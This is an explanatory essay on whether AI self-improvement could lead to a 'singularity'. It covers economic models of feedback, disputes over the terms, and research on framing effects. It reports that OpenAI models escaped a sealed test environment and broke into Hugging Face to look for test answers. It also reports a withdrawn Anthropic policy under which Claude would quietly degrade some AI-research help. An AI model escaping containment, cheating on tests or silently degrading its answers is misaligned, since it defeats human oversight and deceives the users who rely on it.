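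The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions already require every increase to be at least a minimum size, δ. That is true, but the objection then applies to the premise that each system will always be followed by one at least that much better. Chalmers accepted that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published responses to his article had focused on it.

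He also relayed a parody from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. It defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would believe it. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what teaching can achieve. AI design may well be different, but an argument of this form can't show that without facts about AI design.

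### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that those facts are favourable. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim that growth would then keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

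Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He pointed out that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It also concerns design skill, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

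Thorstad expects growth to slow mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for it by spending far more. Thorstad also cites the eighteenfold fall against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model of an intelligence explosion, which assumed that roughly constant effort had kept the doubling on schedule.

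Ord explains why the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether self-improvement would lead to runaway growth. In a standard economic model of research, yearly progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and A is the efficiency of the technology. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If the number of human researchers is fixed, percentage growth slows whenever β is above zero.

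Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.2, and growth accelerates. Ideas get harder to find just as quickly as before, but the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. Whether growth accelerates despite diminishing returns therefore depends on whether λ is larger than β, which this argument doesn't establish.

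Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. At least for the games, this result depends on the scale. Researchers rate chess programs in Elo points, and Ord notes that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. It is hard to say which scale is right for "intelligence", but we may not need to, because an intelligence explosion depends on how much a gain in ability, on whatever scale, speeds up the search for the next gain.

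Chalmers had a fallback argument in case AI design ran into limits. He thought a being that could achieve in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us, even if its individual thoughts were no cleverer than ours. But such a being would need a great deal of fast hardware, so Thorstad's other objections, about bottlenecks and physical limits, apply directly to this argument.

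### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be for runaway growth. Their model uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more fertiliser gives 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5.

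The model starts from algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability. If better methods halve the computing power required, A doubles. By one simple measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Researchers increase A every year, and its current level affects the size of that increase in two ways.

One route is direct, and the economists call it the self-feedback loop. Existing methods can make new ones easier to find, or harder to find if the easy discoveries are already gone. If raising A by 1% raises yearly improvements by 0.5% through this loop, its elasticity is 0.5. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1.

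The other route, called the core feedback loop, goes through the AI models themselves. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models help to find further improvements. The strength of the loop is the product of these two effects. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises yearly improvements by 0.35%, its strength is 2 × 0.35 = 0.7.

Adding the two gives a total elasticity of 1.2. If A is 1% higher, yearly improvements are 1.2% higher, so they are a larger percentage of A and the growth rate rises. This happens whenever the total is above 1. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. Below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, though A keeps growing.

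Cunningham and colleagues call the first of these outcomes "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They use this term instead of RSI partly because people have defined RSI in many different ways. Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026) that they care about RSI because they want to forecast whether capabilities will accelerate. A definition based on autonomy doesn't settle that question, because AI could take over all the research and progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

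The condition about outside inputs makes it hard to show that the new term applies. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before is evidence of acceleration, but AI companies have also been adding staff and chips rapidly. To find out whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, we would need to know how fast the models would have improved without those additions.

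### Three elasticities compared

Small differences in the total elasticity, E, have large effects over time. Suppose that E stays constant, outside inputs are fixed, and A's first doubling takes one year. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before.

| Total elasticity | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | Infinitely many doublings |
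|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years | 101 years | Never |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |

With a total elasticity of 1.2, the doublings take 1 year, 0.87 years, 0.76 years and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but their lengths add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. The modelled quantity then becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With an elasticity of 1.05, the singularity would come after about 29 years, and with 1.5, after about 3.4 years. Ord warns that behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences like these, while measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy.

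Chalmers calls growth to infinity the strict sense of "singularity" and prefers a moderate one, an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism whether or not anything becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Their definition excludes AI that became a million times more capable in a week and then stopped improving, which Good and Chalmers would surely call an intelligence explosion.

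### Why a real system would not reach infinity

In the 1.2 example, the 44th doubling would have to take less than a day, and later ones less than a second. But an AI system has to be trained and tested before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, even a minute, then only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so total growth over that period is finite too, however large the gain from each round.

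Growth can be faster than exponential, and accelerate forever, without becoming infinite on any date. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Several economic models rule this out because they assume continuous feedback and a constant elasticity. Under those assumptions, any elasticity above 1 leads to infinity by a finite date.

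In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a case where the generation time shrinks to nothing. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, physical work such as refitting a chip factory would limit how short each doubling could get.

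Bottlenecks, another of Thorstad's objections, can also lower the elasticity itself. By Amdahl's law, if training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, so they think temporary "growth spurts" are likely. The total elasticity would rise above 1 for a time, then fall back as the unimproved parts came to account for most of the computing power used.

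The missing input might be human judgement about what to study, training data, or computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how far research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

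World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at just 13% of tasks automated, but that figure assumes that slow progress on the tasks only people can do never holds back the rest. The article adds that such bottlenecks are probably important, but that automating new tasks quickly enough could offset them.

More capable AI earns more revenue, which can ease some bottlenecks by paying for the chips and data needed to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops in a later version of their model, where the loops can push a system over the threshold even if the core loop alone would not. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

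A real system would therefore depart from the curve before infinity, but it could do so early or late. Thorstad mentions a famous model from 1960 in which continued hyperbolic growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. Population grew very fast from 1900 to 1975, from 1.6 billion to 4 billion, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord accepts that something similar will probably happen with AI, but points out that a curve that fits only briefly might still fit across an enormous range of abilities.

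Whether progress levels off also depends on the measure. If AI systems make fewer and fewer mistakes on some set of tasks until they make none, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete reliably, is somewhat like the average time between mistakes. It could in principle go to infinity while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

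Cunningham and colleagues have a related worry about "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at work that improves AI, such as making code run faster, but improves much less at the broader abilities that drive the economy. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. In 2010, Chalmers similarly noted that an explosion in programming ability might not bring much progress on social problems.

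### How close is AI to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and rewrote their condition for such acceleration as three factors whose product must exceed 1.

The first factor is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They assumed that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They estimated the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The remaining factor is how much each point adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, the threshold is a 15% increase in research productivity per point.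 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

They then estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

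The economists think even 9% is probably too high for the period, because it is based on self-reports and staff time is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and they believe the figure has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have brought a gain of about 19%. By late 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a twelvefold gain, but without that model's score on the index, we can't calculate the gain per point.

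The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which 9% would exceed. The threshold would be higher, however, if research effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, because each unit of effort would then be achieving less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the calculation is weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun, and weaker evidence that it is far away.

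Better measurements might not tell us whether growth would run away either. Ord points out that a singularity depends on the relationship between ability and progress throughout the future, not just now. A total elasticity above 1 today is therefore evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and a value below 1 can't rule one out.

### Fast progress without self-amplification

AI progress can also be very fast without being self-amplifying. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a number that works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It measures whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or a smaller improvement in the next development cycle:

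R = χa ÷ σ

Here a is how much better AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 4, χ is 0.75 and σ is 2, then R is 1.5 and improvements amplify from cycle to cycle. If human reviewers can't keep up with the AI's output and χ falls to 0.4, R drops to 0.8 and the effects of each improvement die away, even though the AI is as capable as before.

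In Burtsev's basic model, R doesn't depend on the overall pace of research. A company that doubles its research budget might progress twice as fast, but this strengthens the feedback and the resistance to it equally. Progress can therefore be very rapid while R is below 1, and a system with R only just above 1 amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, at a total elasticity of 1.01 each doubling takes 99.3% as long as the last, a change too small to notice on a benchmark chart.

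Spending more can't make amplification arbitrarily fast, because each improvement must be built into a new system before it can help produce the next improvement. However large the budget, a small gain grows by at most a factor of R per development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain grows at most 1.5-fold every six months, and faster growth requires a shorter cycle.

Amplification can also end on its own. In Burtsev's reference scenario, progress gets steadily harder as AI approaches the limit of what the current research approach can achieve. With χa fixed at 3, R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 a third of the way to that limit, before the halfway point that Burtsev uses to represent AGI. A new approach could move the limit and restart the process. Burtsev intends the scenarios to show how the model behaves, not to forecast.

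Burtsev's model also covers several companies that learn from one another. For example, two AI labs might each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, so that neither is self-amplifying alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared software and departing staff, the pair has an R of 1.1. Even a thorough assessor who looked at only one lab could conclude that improvements there were dying away, even though the industry had already passed the threshold.

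## Why do some researchers object to these words, and why do others keep them?

Economists who model self-improvement can define their quantities and avoid dramatic words, but most people who talk about AI have no equations to use instead. Researchers who object to "singularity" or "recursive self-improvement" sometimes mean that the event hasn't happened, and sometimes that the word would be a bad one even if it had.

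### "Wishful mnemonics"

Drew McDermott, who much later objected to Chalmers's argument, made an early general complaint about the language of AI research in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). He wrote that the field had always been on the border of respectability, and to keep it credible he ridiculed three habits of sloppy thinking. He called one of them "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being the name a programmer gives to part of a program. According to Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics*, researchers were choosing names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL without any evidence that the parts did what the names implied. A computer runs the same instructions whatever the name is, so the name can only mislead people, including the programmer. The remedy is to substitute a meaningless label and see whether the claim still convinces anyone.

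McDermott was writing about programs, not forecasts. His warning applies quite well to "self-improvement", because researchers use that name for very different kinds of working systems, as Chen and colleagues found. It applies less well to "singularity", which names a supposed event and so has no component to mislabel. McDermott wasn't asking AI researchers to be timid, since he thought they could make progress only by pursuing weird ideas. According to Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he admitted to the same bad habits.

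### July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The company had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with their usual refusals reduced. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The next day, Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances, including the break-in.

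Three days later, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Morse, 2026). "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said. "This is the moment." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about the singularity over lunch without being serious, and he said he expected it to be hugely positive for the world. He also described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’*.

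Altman had been more careful in "The Gentle Singularity", an essay of June 2025. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* quotes the essay, where Altman describes a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguishes it from an AI that updates its own code with complete autonomy. The podcast remark had no such qualification, and reporters supplied their own meaning. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) said he was claiming that AI had reached a threshold at which it can improve itself and may be difficult to fully control, but it doesn't quote him mentioning self-improvement or control.

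Many of the objections concerned facts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Business Insider that AI had not crossed the threshold and that he doubted Altman believed it had. Altman had said in June that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That forecast contradicts his claim that AI has crossed the threshold if a singularity requires AI to do much of the work of improving AI, but the two are compatible if the singularity is gradual, as he describes it.

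The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning from experience. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing them to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter made a similar point in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Training fixes a model's weights, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. To make it more capable, people would have to train it further, with new data and many chips. This is correct about a single model. It would rule out self-improvement in Lermen's narrow sense, but not an AI that designs a better successor. Riemer and Peter accept that models already help with training data and code, but point out that people start and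 run every such loop.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that AI has reached the singularity and objected to the word itself. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of the chief executives had defined the term, then tried several definitions himself and found that AI met none of them. People can still switch AI off, and they have not merged with computers as Kurzweil predicted they would. By Marcus's count, current AI could manage at most two of the ten things he thinks an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. He was writing before an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, so his count may be out of date.

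Other objections would hold however much AI progressed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity", which is a point about what the word means. Riemer and Peter rejected the idea of machines "surpassing" human intelligence because they don't think the two can be ranked on a single scale. They agreed with Marcus that the singularity hadn't arrived, but they think the term has a precise meaning, whereas Marcus's subtitle says that nobody knows what it means.

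Some people sided with Altman. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, said the break-in showed that AI was already out of human control. An expert at the Technion, an Israeli university, thought Altman might be right, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*. The newspaper defines the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results, which is a far easier standard to meet than Good's or Vinge's.

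### No test for whether it has happened

Marcus's complaint about definitions is especially serious for Altman's gradual version. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat every new capability as another sign of it. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim. Bostrom's image of a traveller falling into a black hole raises the same problem. The traveller passes the point of no return without noticing anything unusual, so if the comparison is right, neither Altman nor Russell could settle the matter by looking around them.

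Without an agreed test for a singularity, commentators interpreted the Hugging Face break-in differently. Barrat took it as evidence of lost control. Marcus said that a person had launched the exercise and that a physical firewall would have prevented the escape. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, accepted that escaping and losing control would be part of a singularity, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Good's argument, by contrast, doesn't depend on where a machine's goals come from.

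However, a claim can be meaningful without an exact starting date. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they agree that it happened. Some versions of the singularity, such as Hanson's and Vinge's, also come with tests. Shivam thinks recursive self-improvement is checkable in principle, because either a system is doing it or it isn't. That is true only once someone has chosen one of the competing definitions. The objection therefore counts against using the words without defining them.

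### Several claims in one word

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together. The first is that within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at almost every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams adds that each claim combines a direction with a speed, so someone could agree about where AI is heading but reject the timing.

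People who hear one word for all of this can easily take evidence for one part as evidence for the rest. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is relevant to whether AI will automate AI research, but it has little bearing on how quickly hospitals or governments will change. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* criticizes discussions for failing to distinguish faster progress in models from wider economic effects, which depend mostly on deployment and adoption.

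Suppose a forecaster gives the first of Williams's claims a probability of 70%, the second 60% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are. The probability of all three is then 21%. If new evidence raises the first to 90% and doesn't affect the other two, the probability of all three rises to 27%, an increase of only six percentage points. Someone who thinks of the three claims as one thing called "the singularity" might raise that probability by twenty points.

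But an argument also links the claims, and it is reasonable to name a chain of argument. Williams needed a name for this one and called it the "superintelligence perspective". More worryingly, bundling the claims may lead people to reject all of them because they reject one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith doubts that the debate about an explosion is the right one to have. Two months earlier, introducing an essay on the subject, he had said that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not an explosion came first. If he is right, it would be a mistake for readers to stop worrying about powerful AI because they had become convinced there would be no explosion.

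### The analogy with physics

The novelist and futurist Ramez Naam objected to "singularity" because the word already has a meaning in mathematics and physics. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a published debate with Dvorsky, he said that a singularity is a divide-by-zero moment in mathematics and a place where the equations break down in physics. He thought smarter-than-human AI would change the world a lot, but that the change didn't deserve such a grandiose word because nothing would go to infinity.

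George Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming AI would go to infinity, only that it would reach a very high level fairly quickly. He took "singularity" to refer to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which outsiders can't see. *Is This the Singularity?* defends Vinge similarly, suggesting that he may not have intended a strict analogy with gravity.

This is a fair account of Vinge, but an event horizon is not the same as a singularity. The horizon of a black hole is the point of no return, and anyone who crosses it will inevitably reach the singularity further in. Kahn (2025) thought Altman might be right that humanity had passed the event horizon, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the people building AI increasingly believe the same. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody can now prevent the outcome, but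 few of them seem to mean that. Altman said on the podcast that the curve could still go one way or another, and Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. The comparison with physics therefore does more harm by implying inevitability than by implying infinity, since some of the economists' models do include infinite growth, while the inevitability comes only from the metaphor.

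### Religious overtones

Naam also complained of a "quasi-religious or eschatological" aura. In his view, people worried about their health, the climate or poverty could tell themselves that the Singularity would solve the problem. Dvorsky started the debate because a Popular Science article had called the idea a faith-based initiative infused with science fiction.

Kurzweil has said many things that support this objection. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that by 2029, diligent people will get back a full year of life expectancy for every year they live. Asked whether anyone present would live for five hundred years, he said, "Absolutely." The hope of escaping death is certainly religious, but the 2029 claim is also a prediction about medicine that life expectancy statistics could contradict. Its main weakness is that self-improving AI would not by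 itself extend anyone's life, because researchers would still need to find treatments and show that they work.

A belief's resemblance to religion can explain why people hold it too firmly, and it is a reason to ask what would change their minds. But the resemblance has no bearing on whether machines can design better machines, so it neither strengthens nor weakens Good's argument or Thorstad's objections.

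### Whose "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (November 2026) argues that what counts as the "self" in recursive self-improvement depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. An improvement loop needs a signal that separates better results from worse ones. He quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that every such loop amounts to a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. A test can often replace that judgement for code, but a model has no signal of similar quality for choosing a research question. Salvaggio says a closed loop produces noise instead of progress, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

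As evidence, he cites an experiment on whether AI agents can do AI research. The experimenters took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Without seeing the paper, agents had to design an experiment to answer each question, run it and evaluate the results. The human researchers then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but otherwise failed badly, because they made poor use of feedback and kept using approaches that plainly weren't working.

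If people choose the question, define success and decide when to start over, calling the process "self-improvement" credits the system with what its developers did. Such wording can also shift blame. Riemer and Peter object to the phrase "agent going rogue" because it blames the technology for the Hugging Face break-in and excuses OpenAI's engineering.

But "self" doesn't have to imply agency, as in "self-cleaning oven". It might only mean that AI is both the thing that improves and part of what improves it. The experiment is also evidence only about particular models in 2026. If later agents learn to abandon bad ideas, this part of Salvaggio's objection will be weaker, but his question about where to draw the boundary will remain. A forecaster can avoid the problem by dropping "self" and predicting when AI will choose the research questions, judge the results and build the next model without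 people.

### Marketing

Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke. Salvaggio similarly observes that Anthropic was about to list its shares, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, when METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration came out. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, had already reported that many researchers regarded company leaders' claims about imminent superhuman AI as marketing spin.

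The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun describes a similar rush to use "RSI". A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in May 2026, and the newspaper cites TechCrunch's complaint that companies were presenting ordinary coding automation as RSI, without any common standard. Under the loosest definition, a company whose programmers use an AI assistant can advertise recursive self-improvement without saying anything false.

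A financial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. It also doesn't explain everyone's use of these ideas. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing down AI development, in case automated research moved faster than people could oversee it. That would be an odd way to promote their products, although alarming claims can also impress investors, and critics accused Altman of selling superintelligence and fear at once.

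*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of its own productivity. The same mix seems most likely for the industry as a whole. Sincere people can still be wrong, so a claim needs to be examined whether or not it is marketing.

### The case for keeping the words

The simplest argument for keeping these words is that they name a real hypothesis. People have argued for and against an "intelligence explosion" since 1965, and a new name would make those arguments harder to find.

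Yampolskiy, who rejected Altman's claim, still finds "singularity" useful. He told Popular Science that once machines take over science and engineering, progress will be too fast for people to keep up. He already sees a small version of this in AI research, where so many papers appear that even experts no longer know the state of the art. The example also shows how easily the word's meaning shifts, since people can write more papers than anyone can read without any help from machines.

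Supporters can also say that the words are widely known, and "singularity" does seem to be, but the replies to Altman suggest that people understand different things by it. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, handled this well by letting readers who prefer another definition see exactly what he was denying. He gave the definition he was familiar with, a point at which AI transforms civilisation in ways that people can't control or predict, before saying, "We aren't there yet."

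The best argument for the dramatic words may be that milder ones can hide what a speaker is claiming. Axios reports that Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", which sounds more sober but could also describe computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades with people doing the research. Anthropic also says that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. A listener could infer something like this from "recursive self-improvement" but not from "the AI exponential".

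Dvorsky agreed with Naam that it was time to retire "singularity", because the word describes what we don't know. He suggested replacing it with "Machine Intelligence Explosion", which is hardly less dramatic, or "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies", which few people would understand. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam does keep the term RSI, though he notes how loosely people use it. He separates the term from the conclusion that growth will run away, arguing that even fully autonomous RSI need not lead to it. He estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

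### Can a word make people too sceptical?

Dramatic words could also lead people to dismiss an argument too readily, although most of the objections assume that they make people believe too much. Al Jazeera explained Altman's remark by referring to *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina* and *The Matrix*, and a reader who associates an argument with films may not look for its premises. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, people in 1965 treated Good's idea as an intellectual amusement. Dvorsky thought the baggage attached to "singularity" had made it fashionable to deny the whole idea.

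If he is right, the stigma could push people's AI timelines later. Someone whose evidence points to 2035 might say 2050 for fear of sounding like a crank, or might leave self-improvement out of the forecast. The stigma might change only what people say in public and not what they believe, but outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

The programmer Simon Willison's reaction to an Anthropic policy may be an example. Anthropic had announced that Claude Fable 5 would quietly give less effective help with some requests related to AI development, a policy it withdrew after widespread criticism. Willison wrote that the justification "still feels pretty science-fiction to me", and mentioned that it talked about recursive self-improvement. But he also didn't want a model to corrupt its answers silently, an objection unrelated to the phrase. We can't tell how much the phrase affected his judgement,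 and he wasn't giving a forecast.

The replies to Altman suggest that people can reject the word without dismissing the concern. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted more oversight and thought the leading companies might need to slow down together. Marcus warned that superintelligence could get out of control, though he thought this was most likely to happen after this decade. But both had studied AI for years, and stigma would probably have more effect on people new to the argument.

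Evidence that the words make people expect AI sooner is no better. Salvaggio says that a belief in recursion, together with METR's report, has led influential observers to shorten their timelines. But METR's report contained new estimates of how fast AI was improving, and those alone could have changed their minds. In July, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11%. That figure can't show whether Altman's remark had any effect, because there is no price from just before the podcast to compare it with and because AGI is a different event.

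To measure the effect, researchers would have to describe the same event to two randomly chosen groups, call it "the singularity" for only one of them, and compare the dates they predict. They would also need to analyze different audiences separately, because the word might lead investors to expect AI earlier and academics to expect it later, and the average could then show no effect.

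## Does expertise protect judgement from the effects of wording?

Psychologists have studied for decades how wording affects judgement, and the same kind of experiment could show whether the word "singularity" changes forecasts. Most of these experiments concern medicine, money or moral puzzles, but several tested professionals, so they offer some evidence on whether experts are less sensitive to wording.

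### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people in the United States. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Under Program B, there was a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose Program A. Another 155 students read the same story with the options described in terms of deaths. Under the certain option, "400 people will die". Under the gamble, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

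If exactly 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. This suggests a strict test for a framing effect, in which randomly chosen groups must respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions. Asking one group about "AGI" and another about "the singularity" fails the test, because these are different events under most definitions.

Many studies of "framing" would fail it too. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) distinguishes equivalent descriptions from "emphasis framing", which draws attention to different aspects of an issue, such as calling aid to the poor a humanitarian act or a government expense. It cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% studied emphasis and about 20% studied equivalent descriptions.

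Even in the disease problem, the two wordings may differ in meaning. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. Kühberger made the effect disappear in 1995 by adding that 400 people would not be saved. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 variants and concluded that part of the effect comes from descriptions that leave out different things. Some of the effect remained when the descriptions were complete, but only 97 people had seen those versions. DeKay (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between complete descriptions, and reported in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* that the effect remained. The original result seems to combine a difference in meaning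 with a real framing effect.

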